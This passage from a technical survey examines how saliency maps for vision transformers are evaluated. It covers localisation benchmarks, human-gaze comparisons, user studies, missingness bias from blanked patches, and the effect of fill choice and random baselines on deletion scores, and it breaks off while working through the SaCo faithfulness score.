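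Arras and colleagues object to IoU because a classifier may recognise a bird by its beak alone, and a faithful map would then leave most of the bird unmarked. Their own two measures are more tolerant, but one of them, rank accuracy, still penalises a map if its scores beyond the beak are spread over the background.

### ImageNet segmentation on vision transformers

Chefer and colleagues used two main tests of Transformer Attribution, removal and segmentation. For segmentation, they computed ViT-Base maps for 4,276 ImageNet images with object masks, spanning 445 categories, and thresholded each map at its mean. All values are percentages, and higher is better.

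| Method | Pixel accuracy | mAP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Mean IoU ranks the methods in the same order as their removal test does when the most important pixels are removed first. When the least important are removed first, rollout swaps places with partial LRP, and LRP swaps with Grad-CAM. This agreement supports the localisation view well, because the removal test used no masks and the segmentation test used no fill.

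Transformer Attribution beat rollout by 6.5 points on mean IoU but by only 1.3 on mAP. Average precision depends only on how the pixels are ranked, so the two methods must rank object pixels above background pixels about equally well. Much of the larger gap in IoU probably comes from thresholding each map at its mean value.

Chefer and colleagues also noted that nobody had settled whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. They left the question open and aimed to do well on the field's accepted benchmarks.

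Other papers soon adopted the test. *IA-RED²* (2021), which makes vision transformers faster by discarding redundant patches, used the same images to argue that its maps locate objects better than raw attention, Grad-CAM and LRP. By the time of *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), thresholding a map and scoring it as a segmentation had become "a standard protocol". That paper studies registers, which are extra tokens that make attention maps less noisy. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, it reports the following scores for last-layer attention:

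| Model | Pixel accuracy | mAP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.6 | 80.6 | 38.3 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 91.4 | 79.0 | 33.9 |

Trained registers improved one score and worsened the other two. The numbers also can't be compared directly with those of Chefer and colleagues. Under the formulas above, mean IoU is always at least half of pixel accuracy. Here it is less than half, so the paper must define at least one of the two differently.

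*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, gives the formula for pixel accuracy as $TP/n$. If only object pixels count as positives, a perfect map of an object that fills 30% of the image would score 30%. The code is worth checking before comparing segmentation scores across papers.

Papers on new methods still present localisation as a headline result. *Playing the network backward* reports a localisation score of 0.711 on ViT-B/16 for its best configuration, and 0.624 when ordinary gradients replace its rule for attention. The best configuration was itself chosen by localisation score, so the 0.711 is partly a result of that selection.

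### Comparing maps with human attention

Some tests replace the object's outline with a record of what people looked at or found useful. *FovEx* (2024) compares maps for ViT-B/16 with eye-tracking data for 1,003 images. Its own method, which imitates human eye movements, scored almost twice as high as Grad-CAM. The viewers had no classification task, so the result shows that the maps resemble human gaze but doesn't support the paper's suggestion that they explain the model's decisions more accurately.

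*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses ClickMe maps, which record the parts of an image that people marked as useful for recognising the object. It compares an ordinary vision transformer with a "harmonised" one, trained so that its gradient maps resemble the human ones. Harmonisation changed the gradient maps considerably, but the correlation between attention rollout and the human maps was 0.39 for the ordinary model and 0.38 for the harmonised one, so rollout alone would not have shown that the training had worked.

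### Do maps help people predict the model?

Colin and colleagues instead asked whether seeing saliency maps helps people predict what a model will do. A participant can succeed at this even if the maps never overlap the labelled object.

The 1,150 participants, recruited online, completed three short training sessions. In each session they saw five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. One group saw only the images and predictions during training. Six other groups also saw maps, each from a different attribution method, and a control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions without using the model. Nobody saw a map during the tests, because a map could reveal the answer without helping participants understand the model.

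If $K$ is the number of training images, the usefulness of a method is

$$\mathrm{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct guess after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct guess after training without maps})}$$

and the overall score combines the three sessions. A score above 1 means that the maps helped.

The researchers used three tasks with about 240 participants each. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier separated two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confuses.

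| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, the improvement was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which hides one region at a time. In the last session, people trained with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the model's output 84% of the time, against 63% for those trained without maps. For the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map, but none of the methods helped with the foxes.

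Colin and colleagues suspect that the foxes were hard because a map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not which features of those parts. It can show that a classifier uses the ears, for example, but not whether it responds to their shape or their colour. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative.

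The husky result shows that a useful map need not highlight the object. The classifier relied on the background, so the maps that revealed this would have scored poorly against an outline of the dog. The study used convolutional networks, and its ranking of methods may not carry over to vision transformers, where "Grad-CAM" refers to more than one procedure.

### When the model has to use the object

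A localisation score measures faithfulness only if the model uses the object itself to classify the image. Zhang and colleagues show a map for the class "sink" that highlights the faucet. They count this as a failure and attribute it to sinks and faucets often appearing together. If the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the pointing game wrongly recorded a faithful map as a miss.

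Arras and colleagues designed CLEVR-XAI to make this premise much safer. Its 10,000 computer-generated images each show three to ten simple shapes on the same grey surface. The model has to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask covers that sphere. The background is uninformative, and a map that always highlights the centre or the largest object will usually miss the target. Objects often stand close together or overlap, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a shape from the empty space around it, as a digit classifier can with a 3.

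Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built a similar test for image classification and ran it on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They rendered cartoon birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and varied the background, lighting and viewpoint at random. When all five parts were missing, a classifier could only guess the species, which confirms that the background contains no clue. ViT-B/16 classified 98% of the test birds correctly, and removing a background object almost never lowered its score for the species by 5% or more.

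The birds are computer models, so the researchers can render one without its beak instead of covering the beak with a grey box. They also removed random bird parts from half of the training images, so a missing beak is not unusual input for the classifier.

Each map receives three scores from 0 to 1. Completeness measures whether the parts that the map marks as important are enough to identify the species, and whether removing them changes the prediction. It also penalises maps that mark irrelevant parts or background objects. Correctness compares the map's total score on each part with the drop in the class score when that part is missing:

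$$\mathrm{Correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar{\rho}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average Spearman correlation, so 0.5 means no relationship. For contrastivity, the researchers choose two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should give more weight to its own two parts than the other map does. Here, too, guessing gives about 0.5.

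| Method on ViT-B/16 | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |

Rollout's mean is misleadingly low because Hesse and colleagues entered zero for its contrastivity, which they could not compute since rollout ignores the class. A random map would get about 0.5. On the other two scores, rollout averages 0.79 and Transformer Attribution 0.82, with rollout slightly ahead on correctness.

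Transformer Attribution's 0.04 lead over Integrated Gradients is also less certain than it looks, because the mean for Integrated Gradients changed by 0.035 when Hesse and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 a second time.

Even the best correctness score, 0.79 for RISE, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. The maps located the important parts better than they ranked them. A mask of the whole bird would not have exposed this weakness, because it marks every part of the bird as equally correct. Removing one part at a time can still miss duplicated evidence, as with the bicycle's wheels.

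## Does a vision transformer behave normally when patches are missing?

Hesse and colleagues could render a bird without its beak because their birds were computer models. In a photograph, a researcher has to cover the beak with other pixels, and the classifier may respond to those pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this response in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They call it missingness bias, meaning a change in the prediction caused by how pixels are blanked rather than by the loss of their content. If the bias is large, a deletion curve mostly measures how the model reacts to black squares, whichever saliency map supplied the ranking.

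Jain and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with 22 million. They had both networks classify 10,000 ImageNet photographs as they removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels one after another. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the patch tokens entirely for ViT-S. They tested three removal orders, which were random, most salient first and least salient first. For both networks, they ranked the patches with the same ResNet-50 saliency map.

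### What black patches do to a ResNet

The ImageNet classes are about equally common in these photographs, so an accurate classifier should predict all 1,000 about equally often. With half the patches black, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, among them maze, carton and crossword puzzle. A photograph with black squares all over it does look a little like a crossword. Jain and colleagues summarised the shift by the entropy of the predictions,

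$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of images that the network assigns to class $c$. A thousand equally common classes give 9.97 bits. If a network called half of all images crossword puzzles and spread the rest evenly over the other classes, the entropy would be 5.98 bits. ResNet-50's entropy fell severely in all three removal orders, while that of ViT-S stayed high.

Individual predictions showed the same difference. ResNet-50's prediction changed after only a few patches were removed, even when the least salient ones, usually background, were removed first. ViT-S kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S predicted either a flatworm or a sea slug.

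To measure how far such wrong answers were from the original, Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a carton are far apart. Once a quarter of the image was gone, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, while ViT-S's were still related to it. The WordNet average covers only images whose prediction changed, so it compares different images for the two networks. The few early changes in ViT-S may come mostly from photographs on which two similar classes were nearly tied, and these would score as similar in WordNet anyway. The entropy and the rate of changed predictions don't have this problem.

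Changing the fill colour made little difference to ResNet-50, whether the fill was the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also leaves some of the content in place, since people can still roughly recognise many fully blurred photographs.

Jain and colleagues also removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and compared the other objects that each network found before and after. The list of objects changed less for ViT-S than for ResNet-50. Some change may be legitimate, since a network can use a surfer as evidence for a surfboard.

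### How token dropping works

The procedure changes one step of the forward pass:

1. Cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a token and add its position embedding, as usual.
2. Delete the tokens of the removed patches. The others keep the position embeddings they already have.
3. Pass the class token and the remaining patch tokens through all the layers, and read the prediction from the class token.

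The position embeddings must be added before any patches are deleted. If they were added afterward, patch 6 would take the position of a missing patch 5, every later patch would also move up by one, and the model would receive a scrambled image.

A transformer can process the shorter list because none of its learned matrices depends on the number of tokens. Attention simply averages over fewer values. If $S$ is the set of remaining tokens, including the class token, then

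$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \in S}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Suppose that in the first layer the class token gives weight 0.1 to itself and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to patches $p$, $q$ and $r$. Dropping $p$ divides the remaining weights by 0.6, so they become 0.17, 0.5 and 0.33. The content of $q$ and $r$ now counts for more, even if $p$ showed only sky. Token dropping therefore removes the fill but still slightly changes the tokens that later layers receive.

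When images in a batch lose different numbers of patches, their token lists have different lengths. Jain and colleagues pad the shorter lists with dummy tokens and block attention to them. Covert and colleagues block attention to the removed patches themselves. In every layer, they set the attention scores for those patches to a large negative number before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero.

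Token dropping can't remove a single pixel or fade a patch to half its strength, because a token is either present or absent. When a region crossed patch borders, Jain and colleagues dropped every token it touched, so ViT-S lost slightly more of the image than ResNet-50 did. Testing a pixel-level map such as DAVE's this way would require summing or averaging its scores within each patch, which discards the fine detail. Methods that learn a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, can't use token dropping while they optimise the mask, so Jain and colleagues could test one such method only on ResNet-50.

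Windowed and hierarchical transformers are harder to handle. The Swin Transformer, one of the models in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, computes attention only within small windows of neighbouring tokens. Between stages it merges each 2 by 2 block of tokens into one, so a 224 by 224 pixel image starts as 56 by 56 tokens and ends as 7 by 7. It then averages this final grid because it has no class token.

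An experimenter can block attention to a missing token inside a window, but the merging step still needs all four tokens in each block, so the experimenter has to choose a fill value for the missing one inside the network. Removing only whole squares of 32 by 32 pixels would keep every block either complete or empty, but it would leave 49 removable regions instead of the 196 of an ordinary ViT. The final average would also still run over fewer positions than in training.

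### Black patches on a transformer, and a test with LIME

The main comparison in the 2022 paper changes both the network and the removal method. An additional experiment separates their effects by blacking out patches on ViT-S. The bias was still much smaller than for ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping tokens reduced it further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer or its training, so deletion results on vision transformers with zero fill, such as those for BiCAM, are more trustworthy than the ResNet results alone would suggest.

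Jain and colleagues then examined how the bias affects a test of saliency maps. They made a LIME map of each image from 1,000 masked copies, removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. They tested each network with four rankings: its own LIME map, a LIME map from a copy of the network trained with a different random seed, a LIME map from the other architecture, and a random map.

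On ResNet-50, all four rankings, including the random one, changed predictions at roughly the same rate, because black patches changed the prediction wherever they fell. On ViT-S, its own map changed predictions fastest, followed by the map from the second ViT-S. The ResNet-50 map and the random map had little effect. We would expect this order from a working test, since two copies of a network probably rely on similar but not identical parts of an image.

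LIME has an advantage in this test because it builds its maps by removing patches the same way the test does. But LIME maps for ResNet-50 had the same advantage and did no better than random.

The bias also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues recomputed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and measured how much the top-ranked patches overlapped for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The overlap was barely higher than for random maps. Dropping tokens from a ViT requires no fill colour, so its maps can't vary with that choice, but this consistency doesn't show that they are correct.

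### Is retraining unnecessary?

ROAR trains new networks on images with holes so that such images resemble the training data. Jain and colleagues tested whether a vision transformer needs this training. They retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with a random 50% of the patches missing from the training images (blacked out for ResNet-50, dropped for ViT-S) and repeated the earlier experiments.

The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions far less often than the original, and the LIME test now separated its own map from the others. For ViT-S, retraining made little difference to the curves or the LIME test results. Jain and colleagues concluded that retraining is unnecessary for vision transformers if the removed patches' tokens are dropped. Researchers can then test the model that made the prediction instead of a retrained substitute.

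This is good evidence that ViT-S doesn't collapse when tokens are missing. It is weaker evidence about deletion areas, because Jain and colleagues counted changed predictions and most deletion scores use probabilities. If a model's probability for "boat" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 and the rest goes to one other class, the prediction stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, does register the fall:

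$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.55} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.41$$

Covert and colleagues used this divergence and reached a different conclusion. They consider training with random masking important because images with missing patches are unlike a model's usual inputs, so its predictions on them may be unreliable. The two findings are compatible because a model's top prediction can stay the same while its probabilities shift. Some of that shift is correct, since a model should be less certain when half the image is missing, and the divergence from the full-image prediction doesn't separate this expected loss of certainty from bias.

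The retraining experiment also covers only one transformer with 22 million parameters. Jain and colleagues trained it with random crops and mirror images as the only augmentations, whereas many public vision transformers learn from more heavily altered images. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, give a sense of how much training can matter. They work with three versions of ViT-B/16 and score each patch by the drop in the correct class's probability when its token alone is missing:

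$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Removing the 20 highest-scoring patches, about a tenth of the image, lowered the probability by an average of 0.20 for the version trained with labels and 0.21 for DINO, a version pretrained without labels. The drop was only 0.08 for MAE. This may be because MAE was pretrained to reconstruct images with most of their patches hidden, though the three versions also rely on different parts of the image.

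Kang and colleagues chose token dropping because of the 2022 results, and they support the choice with eight photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified after masking but the transformers classified correctly. Their appendix has a more informative comparison, in which they judged whether each model relied more on the object or on its surroundings in 4,375 images, first by dropping tokens and then by adding noise to either region. The two methods gave the same answer for 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the model and on how they summarised the token scores, so the choice of removal method often changed the result. Agreement was lowest for the label-trained model. Neither method is a reliable reference for the other, because noise leaves some of the content visible and dropping one token at a time misses evidence repeated across tokens.

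### A transformer that black patches do mislead

Wong, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later helped find a clear bias in vision transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on medical images, including brain scans, chest X-rays and slides of breast tissue. When they blacked out parts of the brain scans, the predictions shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. The shift persisted when they spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

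They measured the bias by the divergence between the class frequencies on masked images, $P'$, and those on intact images, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_c P'_c \ln \frac{P'_c}{P_c}$$

If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. Random masks sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" still counts towards the bias then, even though it is a reasonable answer. Opposite errors also cancel, so the bias would be zero if masking changed as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy.

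Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies, including fine-tuning on masked images and blocking attention to the missing patches, as Jain and colleagues do. Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction $Wz + b$ to its class scores $z$, fitted so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the original prediction on the intact one. This correction often reduced the bias more than attention blocking did. Dropping tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned medical model will be free of bias, even though it worked well for ViT-S on ImageNet.

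The correction has few parameters when there are few classes, but for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, $W$ and $b$ would have about a million entries, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases. A deletion test on the corrected scores also evaluates a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

### The fill decides which map wins

*Back to the Baseline* describes zero as the most used baseline value, and the tests of BiCAM and DAVE on vision transformers both used it. "Zero" can mean black, if the researcher sets the pixels before the usual normalisation, or the mean colour, if they set them afterwards, because normalisation subtracts the mean.

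A linear model shows why this matters. For $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

The best possible deletion ranking puts the largest of these drops first. It is the same ranking as that of Integrated Gradients with $r$ as its baseline. Take two pixels, A with weight 3 and brightness 0.5, and B with weight 1 and brightness 0.9:

| Fill | Drop from removing A | Drop from removing B | Best first choice |
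|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.5 | 0.9 | A |
| Mean colour (0.45) | 0.15 | 0.45 | B |

Both rows use the same model and image, but a map that ranks A first wins under one fill and loses under the other. Both results are valid because the first row measures each pixel's effect compared with black, and the second measures it compared with the mean.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all produce the best ranking when the fill is black. It also states that the plain gradient is best when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, but this has the wrong sign. Such noise brightens pixels on average, so it raises the score where the weight is positive, and the reverse of the gradient's ranking lowers the score fastest. The general conclusion that the best map depends on the fill still holds despite this error.

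The paper tested a pretrained ViT with 16-pixel patches, using 6,000 explanations and nine fills, including black, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. Changing the fill altered the deletion ranking of the attribution methods as much as it did for a ResNet50. The insertion ranking was much steadier than the deletion ranking on the ResNet50, but only slightly steadier on the ViT.

Even the steadier ranking on the ResNet50 may not be a good sign. About 80% of the insertion area there came from images far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. Insertion would then favour whichever map moves the image back towards the training data soonest. Some researchers have proposed using the difference between the insertion and deletion areas as a remedy, but with twelve methods and ten fills on the ResNet50, the ranking still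 depended on the fill.

A more natural-looking fill can defeat the purpose of the test. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map ranks the snow first. But a generative model will fill that region with more snow, so the score won't fall. *Back to the Baseline* proposes optimising a fill image for each network so that the layer before the classification head outputs zeros. On the ResNet50, this removed information while staying closer to the training data than the standard fills did. However, networks are harder to compare when each gets a different fill.

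### Comparing deletion areas across models

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows how the effects of the model, the saliency map and the fill can be hard to separate. It uses wafer maps, 64 by 64 pixel images that mark the faulty chips on a silicon disc. ViT-Tiny with attention rollout had a deletion area of 0.211. With Grad-CAM, the deletion area was 0.432 for Swin-Tiny, 0.495 for a ResNet18 and 0.525 for DenseNet121. Because the comparison changes both the network and the saliency method, either could explain the low figure for ViT-Tiny.

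Controls in the paper's supplement largely separate the two. The table gives deletion areas for one training run of each network.

| Network and its method | Method's ranking, zero fill | Random pixels, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Method's ranking, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
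| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The four networks have nearly the same area when random pixels are zeroed, so ViT-Tiny isn't unusually sensitive to scattered zeros. Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny had an area of 0.492, no better than random. Under this fill, most of rollout's advantage seems to come from the map. The order of the networks also stayed the same on the 140 images that all four classified correctly, so differences in accuracy are an unlikely explanation.

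The random control isn't a perfect match for rollout, though. Rollout ranks whole patches of 4 by 4 pixels, while the control removes single pixels across the image and so damages many patches at once.

The last column is a bigger problem for any general claim. With a blur in place of zeros, ViT-Tiny falls from first place to third, and ResNet18 moves to first. In this dataset, zero marks the area outside the wafer, so every training image contains it. The paper defends zero fill for that reason and suggests that a blur leaves traces of a compact defect.

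On photographs of industrial products, with pretrained networks and zero fill, rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst area of the four, 0.770, while RISE had 0.656 on the same network. The supplement gives no random-order areas for the blur or for these photographs, so it is unclear how much of either reversal comes from the maps rather than the networks.

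## Do removal scores separate explanations from random maps?

Random attribution gives every pixel a random score, so it contains no information about the model or the image. Any useful saliency method should beat it. If a removal score can't separate a method from random attribution, a good result on that score is no evidence that the method works.

Wu and colleagues ran this check with ten saliency methods, three vision transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They removed pixels cumulatively, 10% at a time, by replacing them with the image's mean value. They removed the most important pixels first for three of their scores (AOPC, log-odds and the area under the accuracy curve) and the least important first for a fourth.

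On these scores, random attribution did about as well as several established methods. It sometimes beat Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT, which combines token features, their gradients and attention weights. Transformer Attribution did best on the removal test in the paper that introduced it, but that paper compared it only with other saliency methods.

On all three datasets, Integrated Gradients ranked first on every score that removed the most important pixels first, but last on the scores that removed the least important pixels first.

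### Why random maps do so well

Wu and colleagues examined one ImageNet photograph that ViT-B classified as a linnet, a small finch. They removed its pixels in three separate runs, ranking them by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention and by a random map. In all three runs, the probability of "linnet" had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that.

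AOPC averages 11 readings, taken at 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% removal. Eight of them come at 30% or later, when the model's confidence can barely fall further. Suppose one map causes drops of 0.6 and 0.85 at the 10% and 20% steps, a much worse map causes drops of 0.2 and 0.6, and both stay at 0.93 from then on. Their AOPC scores are 0.81 and 0.75, which are close because the maps differ on only two of the 11 readings.

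This doesn't explain why a random map destroys the prediction so quickly. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, had seen the same effect on VGG-16, where removing random pixels initially lowered the class score faster than removing the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. They noticed that the saliency methods with the fastest score drops also scattered their top pixels across the image, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form a connected region.

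To separate the effect of where the removed pixels were from the effect of how widely they were scattered, Wang and Wang removed a random selection of the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order or in a fully random order, so both location and scatter mattered.

Scattering the removed pixels probably does even more damage to a vision transformer. Removing 30% of the pixels at random takes about 77 of the 256 pixels in each patch, which alters practically every token the model receives. A map with one score per patch instead removes about 59 of the 196 patches and leaves the other 137 nearly untouched. The random map therefore has an advantage that has nothing to do with finding important content.

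The same effect could account for much of the Integrated Gradients result. Its maps score single pixels, so its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels both tend to be scattered. Removing either set first would damage the whole image, which counts in the method's favor when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and against it when the lowest-ranked are.

### Using both removal orders

How much a deletion score can reveal depends on how well the model copes with random removal. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measure each map by its improvement over a random order. If $R$ is the area under the random curve, $D$ the area when the most important regions go first and $L$ the area when the least important go first, the two improvements are

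$$R - D \qquad \text{and} \qquad L - R$$

Each area lies between 0 and 1. If random removal lowers the prediction so quickly that $R$ is only 0.1, even a perfect map can beat it by at most 0.1 when the most important regions are removed first, but by up to 0.9 when the least important are removed first.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* shows this on a vision transformer. The table compares Transformer Attribution with uniform random maps on 2,000 images as pruning removes more of the network's weights. Both tests use zero fill.

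| Network | Deletion, Transformer Attribution | Insertion, Transformer Attribution | Random map, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.599 | 0.394 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 0.180 | 0.662 | 0.32 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 0.084 | 0.354 | 0.093 |

On the original network, Transformer Attribution clearly beats the random map in both tests, which is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues' charts suggest. The random maps here also scatter single pixels, but the network keeps about half its confidence on average during random removal, so a better ranking can still make a measurable difference. On the most heavily pruned network, Transformer Attribution and the random map have almost the same deletion score. That score alone would suggest that Transformer Attribution had stopped working, but it still beats the random map by 0.26 on insertion.

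Adding the two improvements cancels $R$:

$$(R - D) + (L - R) = L - D$$

A random order is still random when reversed, so for a random map the expected difference between the scores for the two orders is zero. Su and Luo use this difference as their main score, and it can also be calculated from the two areas that Chefer and colleagues reported. In the 2020 results, the difference was close to zero for LRP but far above zero for Transformer Attribution and attention rollout in both tests. Removal tests that use both orders can therefore separate these two methods from random maps. Wu and colleagues' criticism applies to scores that use one order.

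Blücher and colleagues tested how much it helps to use the difference between the scores from the two removal orders. They ranked several saliency methods on 100 ImageNet images under 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet50. Removing the most influential regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first gave 23. The difference gave only seven, which disagreed mainly about the order of the weaker methods. Under the fills that damaged predictions most, the random map scored better than established methods in both removal orders.

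Blücher and colleagues also found a reversal for Integrated Gradients. When they filled removed regions with content from another training image, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods if the most influential regions were removed first, but last if the least influential were removed first. When a diffusion model filled the regions instead, the two rankings swapped. Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of removal, but the fill evidently matters too. Scattered pixels can't fully explain the reversal either, because Blücher and colleagues averaged the scores within each region.

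For a vision transformer, they found that dropping tokens affected the random curve about as little as the diffusion model did. That keeps $R$ high, which gives a deletion test the most room to tell maps apart. This result is consistent with the LIME test of Jain and colleagues, in which dropping patches according to ViT-S's own map changed predictions much faster than dropping them according to a random map.

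### How much the random floor can tell us

An explanation can beat a random map without being specific to the model it is meant to explain. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tests a transformer that outputs an explanation along with its prediction. In all 40 combinations of task and faithfulness measure, these explanations beat a random map, and so did maps computed for a separate model trained for the same task. Two such models probably use many of the same regions, so a map computed for one will usually beat a random map when tested on the other.

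A method can also score the same as random attribution and still be right about something. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky et al., 2025) reports a removal test on a linear model, whose gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change to any input. The gradient scored only slightly better than random. Replacing a pixel with a baseline value may brighten or darken it, and the gradient doesn't account for that direction. If brightening a pixel supports the class and the baseline is brighter than the pixel, the replacement raises the class score, and the test counts a correct gradient as an error. The paper corrects for this by flipping the sign of the measured change whenever the direction of the replacement and the sign of the gradient don't match.

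Comparing maps on the same image makes removal tests much more sensitive. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares its own method, which learns a soft mask, with nine others on ViT-B/16. With grey fill, the method beat all nine on deletion in image-by-image tests, and its smallest lead, over DAVE, had a p-value of about $10^{-17}$. So removal scores can separate real methods very reliably. But a small p-value doesn't show whether a method leads because it reflects the model better or because of the shape of the regions it removes.

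### How SaCo works

Wu and colleagues' solution is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which removes one group of pixels at a time and puts each group back before removing the next.

1. Rank the pixels by the saliency map and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, from $G_1$ (most important) to $G_K$.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get its salience $s(G_i)$.
3. Replace the pixels of one group with the image's mean value and record the drop $d_i$ in the probability of the predicted class. Restore the group and repeat with the others.
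4. For each pair of groups, check whether removing the one with higher salience caused at least as large a drop. If so, add the difference in salience to the total. If not, subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

In symbols, for each pair with $i < j$,

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} s(G_i) - s(G_j) & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -\big(s(G_i) - s(G_j)\big) & \text{if } d_i < d_j \end{cases} \qquad F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}$$

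The score $F$ ranges from −1, when every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, when every pair is right.

Take three groups with salience 6, 3 and 1, whose removal causes drops of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Pair | Difference in salience | Drops | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.5 and 0.1 | +3 |
| Groups 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.2 | +5 |
| Groups 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | −2 |

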